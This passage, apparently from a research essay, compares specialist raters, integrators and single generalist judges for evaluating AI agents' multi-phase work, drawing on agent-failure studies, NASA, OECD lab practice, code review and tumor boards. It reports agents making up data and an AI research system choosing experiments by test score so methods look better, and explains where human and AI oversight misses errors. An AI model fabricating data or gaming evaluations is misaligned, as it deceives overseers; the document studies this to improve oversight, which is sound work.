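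Checking each citation separately would not reveal the summary's overconfidence, because every cited article could exist and support the sentence that cites it. Two expert reviewers noticed the overconfidence because they could compare the summary with the literature as a whole.

### How long these errors stay hidden

Hu and colleagues' collection gives a rough idea of how common cross-phase errors are. It contains 619 failed runs by six models, averaging about 60 steps. Annotators assigned each failure to one of 12 types, and four of these usually show up only when someone compares the work with the request or with earlier evidence:

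- stopping before the work is done (10.8% of failures)
- making up data (9.1%)
- using the wrong records or time range (8.1%)
- misunderstanding the objective (3.9%)

Together they account for about 32% of the failures. This figure only approximates the share of cross-phase errors, because a specialist who had the request could catch some of these failures, and some of the other eight types can also spread unnoticed from one phase to the next.

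About four fifths of the original errors were mistakes in perception, planning or deciding when to stop, and they usually left the screen looking normal. These errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the final step.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether agents could recover. They replayed each failed run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the original error and let the same model continue from there. Each model tried three times from the same point, with different amounts of help. The last column covers only errors that had spread across more than one application.

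| What the agent was told | Recovered, all six models | Recovered, three strongest models | Went back to the application where the error began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% | 18.0% | 33% |
| That an earlier step was wrong | 6.4% | 24.3% | 39% |
| Which step was wrong, and how | 10.0% | 36.8% | 93% |

Without help, the agents noticed that something was wrong in only 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When an error had spread across applications, they usually corrected the later output and left the source alone. None of the runs recovered that way. A specialist who judges only the last phase could make the same mistake, for example by asking for a clearer post when the list of subscriptions is made up.

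The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. Hu and colleagues report that when the original error was 25 steps back, and so out of view, agents recovered unaided in 0 of 180 attempts. But they recovered in only 5 of 247 attempts when the error was 20 steps back, so the drop is weak evidence that losing sight of the error prevented recovery. The test also measured whether agents could repair their own work, which is harder than judging it.

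### The Mars Climate Orbiter

People have made almost the same mistake as in the enzyme study. In September 1999, the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, disappeared as it arrived at Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a program on the ground that calculated the effect of small thruster firings. The program gave its results in pound-seconds, but the navigation software read them as newton-seconds. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

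Each error was small, but there were many of them. The firings slowed flywheels that controlled the spacecraft's orientation, and they happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected because sunlight pushed unevenly on the craft's asymmetrical solar panels. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the craft daily, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The orbiter's closest approach to Mars should have been 226 kilometres above the surface. Later calculations showed that the errors, which built up over nine months, had lowered it to 57 kilometres. The lowest survivable altitude was thought to be 80.

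A rule about units allows each phase to be checked separately only if somebody enforces it. The project's written specification required newton-seconds, so the thruster program was faulty on its own, and someone could have found the error by checking its output against the specification, without looking at the navigation software. But NASA found that the developers had not used the specification properly, and there was no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end.

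In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the program's files, the navigators could see that something was wrong with the figures. But they could measure the thrust only along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and most of it was at right angles to that line. Later, different methods of calculating the spacecraft's path gave different answers, and the navigators never resolved the discrepancy. They raised their concerns informally and by email instead of through the project's formal system for reporting problems.

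The spacecraft was also calculating the effect of the firings, in the correct units, and sending the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA concluded that comparing these results with the navigators' tracking data early on might have uncovered the error. Edward Stone, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, blamed the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*.

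The navigators were like a generalist who can tell that a result looks wrong but knows too little about the phases to find out why. NASA found that they were unfamiliar with the spacecraft, understaffed and poorly supported by systems engineering, which is responsible for making the parts work together. One accident can't show how common such errors are. The comparison is also limited because the orbiter's teams had divided the work itself as well as the checking.

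### Whether a lone generalist would do better

A supporter of splitting can reply that one person who reads everything will also miss many of these errors. Studies of AI judges support this. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested whether models could find places where a scientific paper and its code disagree, much like comparing the protocol with the code in the enzyme study. Even with both in view, strong models such as GPT-5 detected only 46.7% of the real discrepancies. They had particular trouble when the code did something the paper left out.

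Seeing more of the record does help, though. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* asked AI models to name the component and step responsible for each of 220 failures, with different parts of the record hidden. In the table, "description" includes the task instructions and the system's design, and "inputs" are what each component received before it acted.

| What the model could see | Named the right component | Named the right step |
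|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and description | 66% | 30% |

Adding the inputs or the description alone helped a little, but adding both helped much more. Rerunning the system from the suspected step further raised accuracy at finding the step, to 33%. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, an old model, so current models would probably do better. In one of the three systems, the model found the right step in 8% of cases when the error was in the first third of the run, compared with 52% when it was in the last third.

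Luo and colleagues found a similar benefit when an AI auditor looked for four faults in research methods, such as training on the test data. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty studies but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. Half the studies in the test were faulty, and if only one in ten had been, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would have been correct.

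There is less evidence about people. Hu and colleagues had pairs of annotators use the full record and a checklist to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Each pair agreed in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench*, described earlier, agreed on which step was at fault less than half the time. People may therefore be much better at recognising that a whole task has failed than at finding the cause. However, the tasks differed between the two studies, and a checklist of what a correct result looks like is much harder to write for original research.

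The reply is partly right, because a judge who sees the whole task can still miss a cross-phase error. But a generalist may miss the unit error through inattention or lack of knowledge, and more time or training could help. A specialist who sees only the protocol can't detect the error, however careful they are, because the protocol alone doesn't show it.

### What training leaves uncorrected

If every phase in all four versions of the enzyme study scores 0.9, each version gets the same total of 4.5, so training on these scores does not favour matching units. An agent that mixes up the units in 20% of its attempts may keep doing so indefinitely.

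The specialists' preferences could accidentally change how often this error occurs. If the enzymologist and the programmer both slightly prefer micromolar, the agent will learn to use it in both phases and the error will disappear. But if the programmer prefers nanomolar, the agent will learn to use a different unit in each phase and will make the error every time.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts contain an error within a phase and, independently, 10% contain a cross-phase error. Specialists who catch every error within a phase will approve 70% of the attempts, and a tenth of those will be wrong. If training cuts the share with an error within a phase to 3%, the specialists will approve 97%. A tenth of those will still be wrong, so the share of all attempts that are approved but wrong rises from 7% to 9.7%.

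Rewarding a good-looking final phase can encourage cross-phase errors. Luo and colleagues examined how The AI Scientist v2 chose which of five experiments to pursue or report. Normally it never chose the one with the worst training and validation results. When the researchers altered the test results so that this experiment had the best ones, the system chose it in 49% of trials. Each experiment may be sound, but choosing one for its test score makes the method look better than it is. A rater who sees only the chosen experiment can't tell how many others the system rejected.

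A verdict on the whole task can correct the agent even if the judge misses most of the errors. Suppose a generalist approves every correct version of the enzyme study and rejects only 40% of the wrong ones. If the reward is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, correct versions average 1 and wrong ones average 0.6, so training favours matching units. The signal is weaker than a perfect judge's, but it still favours correct versions as long as the generalist approves them more often than wrong ones.

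## Keeping someone responsible for the whole

A developer who splits the judging can still add a check on the whole task. One person can answer for the overall result, or the specialists can look beyond their own phases. The arrangements catch different cross-phase errors:

| Arrangement | Errors it suits best | Errors it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Wrong goal, missing phase, conclusion too strong | Mismatches in technical detail | One more rater with broad knowledge |
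| Handoff contracts | Mismatches between phases | Anything nobody thought to list | Writing and comparing the lists |
| Overlapping segments | Faults that a neighbouring specialist can recognise | Conflicts between distant phases | A second reading of each boundary |
| Test of the final result | Any error that changes the tested result | Wrong goal, conclusion too strong | A case with a known answer |
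| Discussion | Conflicts that become obvious once specialists compare facts | Facts nobody mentions | Several experts' time at once |

Chemical safety testing, medical publishing, cancer care and software development have long divided judgment among several people, and each offers some evidence about these arrangements.

### An integrator who answers for the fit between phases

An integrator is a rater who works alongside the specialists and is responsible for judging whether the phases fit together and serve the task. The specialists judge the technical quality of each phase, so the integrator needs less expertise than someone rating everything alone.

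Laboratories that test chemicals for safety have a similar role. Their studies often need work at several sites. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sets principles of good laboratory practice for these studies, and its guidance for multi-site studies, OECD (2002), calls for one study plan, one study director and one final report. The director can delegate a phase to a principal investigator at another site, who agrees to follow the plan, reports any departure from it, and assures the director in writing that the work complied with the principles.

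Under the GLP principles (OECD, 1997), a study director can't delegate overall responsibility for a study, which includes approving the plan and the final report. OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999) explains that staff may otherwise receive conflicting instructions. It also suggests that directors spend time working in or observing each discipline that a study involves. Similar training could teach an integrator enough to follow each specialist's reasoning.

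The director accepts responsibility for all the data by signing the final report, but may rely partly on the investigators' written assurances. An integrator who relied on such assurances would miss the unit error, because all five specialists approve the study whether or not the units match. To find the error, the integrator has to compare the protocol's table of concentrations with the line of code that reads it.

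The person responsible for the whole need not read everything. Suppose the request, the report and the material at the four handoffs make up a fifth of the trajectory. Reading only those parts adds 20% to the specialists' total reading, while reading the whole trajectory doubles it. But someone has to find the right parts, and a missing phase may be noticeable only in the full trajectory.

The OECD documents set out rules and reasons but don't measure how many errors directors catch. Directors also have more control than an integrator would. They approve the plan before work begins and can correct problems along the way, whereas an integrator usually receives a finished trajectory.

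### What an integrator may overlook

An integrator who reads everything may still read some parts less carefully than others. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of code review, cites earlier findings that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a code change. Larger changes also tend to get less effective reviews. An integrator could therefore start with the handoffs and read the phases in a different order each time.

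Integrators can also make mistakes when weighing sound evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for safety assessments built from AI-generated research. Each piece of research may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but the uncertainties may be correlated because the pieces share assumptions or methods. Anyone who treats the uncertainties as independent will be too confident in the conclusion.

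Suppose the enzyme study includes three repeat experiments, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all three will be misleading in one study in a thousand. But if the only risk is a bad batch of enzyme that all three use, all three will be misleading in one study in ten. In that case, three specialists could each report the 10% risk correctly, and an integrator who multiplied their figures would get a combined risk 100 times too low. The integrator therefore has to ask what the experiments have in common.

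Training on the integrator's verdicts creates another problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimise AI research for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. If an integrator always checks units but never species, the agent may eventually produce work with consistent units and the wrong species.

### Whether an integrator should know the project

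Research on code review offers some evidence on whether integrators should specialise in one kind of task. Davila and Nunes (2021) analysed 139 papers for *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*. They report that software had more defects after release when its reviewers knew the project less well.

In data from five Microsoft projects, covering about 1.5 million review comments, 65% to 71% of comments were useful when the reviewer had reviewed the file before, compared with 32% to 37% when the reviewer was reviewing it for the first time. The share rose over roughly the first five reviews of a file and then levelled off.

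A useful review comment may point out a confusing name or missing documentation rather than a defect. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to possible defects. Knowing a file may therefore mostly help reviewers suggest how to keep the code tidy.

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, also found no link with familiarity in an open-source project. They classified 2,500 comments by hand and surveyed 160 developers about which kinds were useful. The usefulness of a reviewer's comments was significantly associated with general coding experience, but not with having written or reviewed the file before. Comments were less useful when the same two people had often reviewed each other's work.

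This makes broad experience a safer requirement than familiarity with one kind of study for a developer hiring integrators. The comparison is limited because all these reviewers were programmers reading code, while an integrator has to follow work from several professions. Code reviewers can also return to the same file many times, but every agent trajectory is new.

### Written contracts at each handoff

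A handoff contract states what the earlier phase guarantees, what the later one assumes, and who checks that the two match. The OECD guidance describes a similar arrangement for multi-site laboratory studies. The study plan specifies how data from each site will reach the director, and the principal investigators can show their agreement by signing the plan. The sites need procedures to keep data intact during transfer. A lead quality assurance unit oversees the whole study and pays particular attention to communication between sites.

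An agent's trajectory seldom comes with a contract, but the raters can write one afterwards. In the enzyme study, the enzymologist could list what the protocol guarantees and the programmer could list what the code assumes, without either reading the other's phase:

| Item | Protocol guarantees | Code assumes | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of concentration | Micromolar | Nanomolar | No |
| Order of samples | Lowest concentration first | Lowest concentration first | Yes |
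| Control without the compound | Last column | Last column | Yes |
| Failed readings | Left blank | Blanks skipped | Yes |

A program or an assistant with no knowledge of enzymes could find the mismatch, because the lists contain information that the phase scores leave out.

A contract agreed in advance can also help determine which phase to mark down. If the plan requires micromolar throughout, code that uses another unit is at fault. If the raters write both lists afterwards, they can show that the phases conflict but not which one should change, so the developer may have to penalise both phases or leave the decision to an integrator.

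Contracts work best for facts that fit in a table. If the developer includes the user's request in the contract, it can also cover some errors carried forward from an early phase, such as a search that describes the rat version of an enzyme when the user asked about the human one. It is much harder to list every assumption behind a conclusion such as "this compound is selective".

Writing the lists takes some of each specialist's time, but the developer can reuse a form for similar tasks. The form should have compulsory fields for common sources of trouble, such as units, because an enzymologist who always works in micromolar may not think to mention it. Even a complete contract fails if nobody enforces it. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though the project had specified the correct units in writing.

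### Overlapping segments and extra specialists

A developer can also make neighbouring specialists' segments overlap, so that both specialists judge the handoff. In the enzyme study, the programmer would read the protocol's table of concentrations and the enzymologist would read the code that loads it, so either could notice the unit error.

If the material at each of the four handoffs makes up 5% of the trajectory, reading it a second time adds 20% to the total. However, this covers only neighbouring phases, which make up four of the ten pairs that five phases form. The unsupported claim that the compound is selective, for example, would be missed because the report and the protocol are not neighbours.

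Reviewers' work overlaps more completely at medical journals, where every reviewer reads the whole paper. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested the effect of adding a statistician. They randomly assigned papers submitted to a Spanish medical journal to four groups. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. One group had only those reviewers, one added a statistician, one gave the clinical reviewers a suggested checklist, and one had both the statistician and the checklist.

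Two evaluators scored each paper on 36 items before and after review, without knowing which group it was in. The total could range from 36 to 180, and the 115 papers in the main analysis started at 84.5 on average. Scores rose by 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without a statistician, and by 9.1 and 11.3 points in the two groups with one. The estimated effect of adding a statistician was 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 6.7.

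*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined this trial with another by the same research team. Across 105 manuscripts, adding a statistician improved quality by 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). Both trials took place at one journal, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The statistician was also a third reader, so the trial can't separate the benefit of statistical expertise from the benefit of having an extra reader. The largest gains were in quantitative methods and clear reporting, which suggests that expertise mattered. But organisation and style also improved, and any careful reader might have helped with those. A fairer test would have compared a statistician with a third clinician.

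The trial supports adding a specialist who sees the whole work, which is different from limiting a specialist to one phase. It also measured how much authors improved their papers after review, not how many faults the reviewers found. A statistician given the whole enzyme study could catch the unit error, but might focus on the statistics and never check the units in the protocol.

The suggested checklist had little effect (0.9 points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.1). Cobo and colleagues did not ask reviewers whether they had used it, so the result is weak evidence against compulsory forms such as handoff contracts. It suggests that just sending raters a checklist may achieve very little.

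### A test of the final result

The developer could also test the agent's work on a case whose answer is already known. In the enzyme study, the developer could run the agent's code and statistics on readings for a compound known to halve the enzyme's activity at 2 micromolar. If the result is 2 nanomolar, something is wrong, even if nobody knows which phase caused it.

The test must include the handoff, so the developer has to supply the concentrations in the same form as the agent's protocol does. If the old readings already come with concentrations in nanomolar, the code will process them correctly and the unit error will go unnoticed.

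A simpler test is whether the answer is possible given the data. If the protocol tested concentrations from 0.5 to 50 micromolar, a halving concentration of 5 nanomolar is a hundred times below the lowest one tested. A program could flag this, as long as it took the range and its unit directly from the protocol.

These tests can also catch small deviations that add up across phases, provided that the known value is accurate to within a few percent.

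But a study can pass every numerical test and still answer the wrong question or draw too strong a conclusion. Original research also has few known answers to check against, and repeating laboratory work may cost more than rating it. If the developer uses the same test throughout training, the agent may learn to recognise the known compound and return the expected answer, so the developer needs to vary the test cases.

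### Discussion before the final score

Hospitals have much more experience of letting specialists confer. In a multidisciplinary cancer meeting, surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists, pathologists and others discuss each patient and recommend a treatment. Kočo, Weekenstroo and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice*, reviewed 41 studies of these meetings. Fourteen of the studies compared the plan before the meeting with the plan after it:

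| Cancer | Plans changed, weighted average | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 53.2% | 53% to 58% |
| Breast | 42.1% | One study |
| Prostate | 27.1% | 1.6% to 43% |
| Colorectal | 16.2% | 6% to 29% |

A changed plan isn't necessarily better. The doctor who wrote the original plan often attended the meeting, and in some studies also judged whether the plan had changed. In one colorectal study, meetings changed 45.5% of tentative plans but only 9.6% of definite ones.

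Because of that difference, a developer might try to save money by holding discussions only when a specialist is unsure. The specialists would then miss the unit error, because all five are confident about their own phases.

Part of the value of these meetings may come from a second look at the evidence. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* describes a study of 149 patients referred to a breast cancer clinic. On review, the team changed the interpretation of the scans in 45% of cases and of the tissue reports in 29%, and recommended different surgery for 52% of patients. The study can't show how many of these changes a second reader could have made without a meeting.

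### Whether patients do better after a meeting

Most studies find that patients whose cases are discussed at a meeting live longer. The summary by Kočo and colleagues lists 12 studies with significantly better survival and three without a significant difference, but their detailed results list 14 and one. They rated the quality of the evidence as very low in 39 of the 41 studies and low in the other two. Treatments often improved over the same years that hospitals introduced meetings, so better treatment may have contributed to the longer survival.

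The most detailed recent figures come from *Association of multidisciplinary team meetings and survival in gastric cancer patients* (Engborg, Hedberg and colleagues, 2026), which followed 7,813 people with stomach cancer in Sweden. Median survival was 12.0 months for patients whose treatment recommendation came from a team meeting and 5.9 months for the others. But the meeting group was younger and fitter. After adjustment for age, fitness, stage of disease and other factors, their death rate was only 11% lower.

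Patients also had to live long enough for a meeting to take place, which makes meetings look better than they are. When Engborg and colleagues left out the 292 people who died within 17 days of diagnosis, the difference shrank to 8%. They note that no randomised trials have tested how these meetings affect survival in stomach cancer. Kočo and colleagues doubt that such trials are feasible for the cancers they reviewed, since many doctors would think it unethical to deny patients a meeting.

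Meetings are expensive, with one British hospital's colorectal meetings costing an estimated £162,734 a year. In two studies, patients also waited longer for surgery after meetings. The conclusions then have to reach whoever acts on them. In *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes*, a review of breast cancer research, the share of patients whose treatment followed the meeting's recommendation ranged from 17% to 93% across studies. Patients' preferences were a common reason that treatment differed from the recommendation.

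Discussion can also fail for ordinary human reasons. *Multidisciplinary team management and the survival of head and neck cancer patients* lists overloaded schedules, lack of interest, miscommunication, mistakes in compiling data, and bias towards a particular plan.

The comparison with rating is loose because doctors in a meeting decide what to do next for a patient, while raters grade finished work. A bad treatment may also eventually show in the patient's health, but a panel of raters may never learn that it approved a wrong result.

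In the enzyme study, discussion would reveal the unit error only if someone mentioned the units. The enzymologist might say that the compound had little effect below 1 micromolar, and the statistician might reply that it halved activity at 5 nanomolar. If they discussed only whether each phase was good, they would just exchange five approvals. The developer could have each specialist begin by stating the main figures that their phase received and passed on.

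Specialists should record their own verdicts before they talk to each other. The experts in Narayanan's reanalysis agreed more closely after talking, but closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. If the original verdicts are kept, the developer can see who changed their mind and check a sample of the changes to find out whether they were right.

### Whether raters check less when others are checking

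Each extra checker gives the others a reason to check less carefully. The specialists may leave the handoffs to the integrator, while the integrator assumes that the specialists would have noticed anything serious. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Its best-known form is the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when others could act too.

In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy at Meta, where programmers sometimes ask a whole team to review a change without naming anyone. In a randomised experiment covering 12,500 programmers, the review system either left such requests as they were or also assigned a reviewer picked at random from the three most suitable. Naming a person cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers did not spend significantly more or less time examining each change,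 and changes that already had a named reviewer did not take longer.

This shows that people start sooner when a job is clearly theirs, but not that they check more carefully, because Rigby and colleagues didn't count the defects found. Davila and Nunes report more direct evidence on that question. Reviews sent to named people were associated with fewer defects than reviews broadcast to a group, though projects using the two methods may differ in other ways.

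Paid raters normally receive individual assignments, so delay is less of a concern than reduced care. A second checker can still be worthwhile if both relax a little. Suppose one person who checks the handoffs alone catches 60% of mismatches. Two people who work just as carefully and make independent mistakes would catch 84%:

share caught by two = 1 − (1 − share caught by each)²

If two raters each relax and catch only 50% of problems, together they still catch 75%, assuming they miss problems independently. One careful rater who catches about 60% would do better only if each of the two caught less than about 37%. But the two may overlook the same problems, in which case a smaller loss of care cancels the benefit.

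A developer can measure whether raters miss more mismatches when they share a check. The developer plants mismatches in trajectories, has one person check some handoffs and two people check others, and tells everyone how many are checking. If each person's detection rate falls sharply when there are two, the developer can assign every handoff to one named rater and have the integrator recheck only a random sample.

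## Several specialists or one judge: accuracy and cost

Specialists are better than a generalist at finding faults within a phase of a task, but worse at finding faults between phases. Using several specialists may therefore not produce better feedback than one generalist would at the same cost, even if the work divides neatly and everyone knows who is good at what. Which option is better depends on how common each kind of fault is and how many generalists a developer could hire for the price of the specialists.

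### A model with assumed numbers

The catch rates in this model are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose each faulty attempt contains exactly one fault, which is a cross-phase error with probability x, and raters catch these shares of the faults:

| Raters | Faults within a phase | Cross-phase errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 85% | 10% |
| One generalist | 55% | 50% |
| Two generalists | 79.75% | 75% |

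The figures for two generalists assume that they make independent mistakes and that either of them can reject an attempt.

The share of all faults caught is:

- specialists: 0.85 × (1 − x) + 0.10 × x = 0.85 − 0.75x
- one generalist: 0.55 × (1 − x) + 0.50 × x = 0.55 − 0.05x

These are equal when x is 0.30/0.70, or about 43%. Splitting wins if cross-phase errors are rarer than that. More generally, if W is the specialists' lead on faults within a phase and C is the generalists' lead on cross-phase errors:

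threshold = W / (W + C)

When the comparison is with two generalists, W falls from 30 percentage points to 5.25 and C rises from 40 to 65, so the threshold drops to about 7.5%.

By a very rough estimate from the failed computer-use runs that Hu and colleagues collected, 32% of failures are cross-phase. At that share, the specialists would catch 61% of faults, compared with 53% for one generalist and 78% for two.

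Counting all faults equally may also make the specialists look better than they are. In this example, if a cross-phase error does twice as much harm as any other fault, cross-phase errors account for 48% of the harm, and even one generalist does better than the specialists.

The specialists' 30-point lead is also uncertain. If a capable generalist caught 70% of the faults within a phase instead of 55%, the threshold against one generalist would fall from 43% to 27%. The HealthBench analysis was a weak test, but it found no advantage for physicians judging cases in their own specialty, which gives some reason to expect a small lead.

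### Generalists who miss the same faults

Adding a second generalist improves accuracy much only if the two miss different things. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer hard multiple-choice questions, some from academic and professional exams and others on 5,000-word stories they had five minutes to read. On the exam questions, four people averaged 57%, and a vote weighted by their confidence raised this to 66%. On the stories, voting raised accuracy only from 49% to 50%. People know different facts, so a vote can fill gaps in their knowledge, but it can't help much when nobody has had time to read the story.

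Generalists who know no enzyme chemistry will likewise all approve a temperature that destroys the enzyme. If each extra generalist catches only 20% of the faults the others missed, two generalists catch 64% of faults within a phase and 60% of cross-phase errors. The table shows how rare cross-phase errors must be for the specialists to outperform the generalists.

| Generalists for the same money | If their mistakes are independent | If their mistakes overlap |
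|---|---|---|
| One | Below 43% | Below 43% |
| Two | Below 7.5% | Below 30% |
| Three | Specialists never win | Below 19% |

Adding an integrator who independently catches half of the cross-phase errors would raise the share of those errors caught from 10% to 55%. An integrator who reads everything costs about as much as another generalist, so if the specialists alone cost as much as two generalists, the fair comparison is now with three. Three generalists who make independent mistakes still catch more faults than the specialists and integrator, however rare cross-phase errors are. If the generalists' mistakes overlap as above, the specialists and integrator catch more as long as fewer than 51% of faults are cross-phase.

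### False alarms

Five specialists also have five chances to reject good work. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound phases, the chance that at least one rejects a sound attempt is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Assume that a generalist wrongly rejects 10% of sound attempts. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 attempts, of which 300 are faulty. It assumes that 30% of the faults are cross-phase and that the generalists' mistakes are independent.

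| Who can reject an attempt | Faulty attempts caught | Sound attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five specialists | 188 | 158 |
| One generalist | 161 | 70 |
| Either of two generalists | 235 | 133 |
| Two generalists, only if both agree | 86 | 7 |

(The counts leave out faulty attempts that a rater rejects for the wrong reason.)

The specialists catch 27 more faulty attempts than one generalist but also reject 88 more sound ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong result is dangerous, but not if each attempt takes days of computing and successes are rare. To reject as few sound attempts as the generalist, each specialist could wrongly reject only about 2% of sound phases.

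### What a reading costs

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 100 records of real people working with coding agents, which averaged about 54,000 tokens, or some 40,000 words. Bowman and colleagues put the normal reading time for a 5,000-word story at 15 to 30 minutes. At that pace, one person would need two to four hours to read an average record. Raters can skim repetitive tool output, but will need longer for code or statistics than for fiction.

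Bowman and colleagues paid participants at least $20 an hour. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid freelancers $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of research, or roughly $52 an hour. At these rates, one reading of an average record costs between $40 and $210. Neither team chose people for expertise in the subject, so specialists would probably cost more. The rules allowed freelancers to pass the work to somebody else, and at least one did. A developer paying for an enzymologist's judgment would have to forbid that.

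Five specialists who split a trajectory and each read an extra 10% of it as context do 1.5 full readings in total, so at equal hourly pay they cost as much as 1.5 generalists. If they charge a third more per hour, they cost as much as two generalists, and if they charge double, as much as three. This assumes everyone reads at the same speed. A generalist who has to look up every term in the protocol will take longer, which makes the specialists cheaper by comparison.

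### Whether AI help can make up for missing expertise

A developer could instead keep one judge and give that judge an AI assistant. Bowman and colleagues tested this with the same two kinds of question. Participants could question a chatbot before answering, and they saw the right answer after each question. The five-minute limit for the stories still applied.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
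|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but not as well as experts. These averages exclude the best participant on each of the two tasks, because the study was meant to test people who lacked the necessary skill. Those two participants scored 84% and 89% without help, while the combined vote of the four others using the model scored 78% and 86%, though on different samples of questions. Finding someone with the skill may therefore help more than giving the model to someone without it.

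Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

They then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had initially answered exactly three correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but those participants did better when the model was wrong.

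Cases where the model is wrong matter most for rating, because a judge who accepts everything would score 75% here without catching any errors. The model was wrong once for each of the 192 people, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had argued for the right answer itself. The overall score implies that people also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. The 38% is well below the 55% assumed for a generalist, though these people worked outside their fields and spent only about seven minutes on each question.

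The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. They read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, which were again right 75% of the time, and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested checks would help a non-expert.

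Ten more people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

The 106 freelancers were more confident in the model's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Offering some freelancers a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent it.

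A rater who starts with an agent's final report is in much the same position. In the enzyme study, a rater who has read that the compound is a very strong inhibitor may take every sound detail of the protocol as support for that claim. Developers could show raters the report last and ask them to judge each phase before they see an assistant's view of it.

### Help that points to the evidence

An assistant can also leave the verdict to the rater and only point out which of the agent's decisions need checking. Sun and colleagues tested how well AI models can do this for software projects. In one experiment, they changed code so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed its tests. For example, a program might score answers by similarity of meaning when the documentation required an exact match. As with the unit error, finding the change meant comparing two parts of the work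 that each looked fine.

The method uses a program to group related pieces of the record, such as a request, the action taken and the response, and to link each piece to its source. A model then reads the grouped evidence and lists the decisions that a person should verify. This usually worked better than giving the model the original material. On the altered code, the score of GLM-5.3, one of the stronger models, rose from 0.56 to 0.71 for locating the changed lines, where 1 is perfect. Its score for understanding what had changed rose less, from 0.68 to 0.71.

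Real interactions were harder. When models had to identify the decision that a user later objected to, the best score was only 0.52. Evidence was also harder to find in longer cases. With the original records, three models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of cases and 42% of the longest third. Grouping the evidence raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

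Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on real problems. Codex disclosed all five problems with the method and none without it. In one task, validation data had leaked into training and made the result look better. In another, a check meant to test a live connection had only read saved responses. These five selected cases show that the method can work, but not how often it will.

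Sun and colleagues did not measure whether a list of decisions helped people judge the work more accurately. Such a list could save a generalist hours of reading and show the protocol's units next to the code's. But a rater who trusts the list may stop looking elsewhere, and even the best models in these tests missed many of the important decisions.

### Using a model as the judge

A developer could also replace the specialists with an AI model. A model can read a whole trajectory far more cheaply than a person, so it can examine each phase in depth and still see all of them. In *GDPval*, automated graders agree with professionals almost as often as professionals agree with one another, and in one test on HealthBench they agree slightly more often. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, accepting the model's answers would have been more accurate than letting people overrule them. *Self Preference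 Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) also reports that stronger models are better judges.

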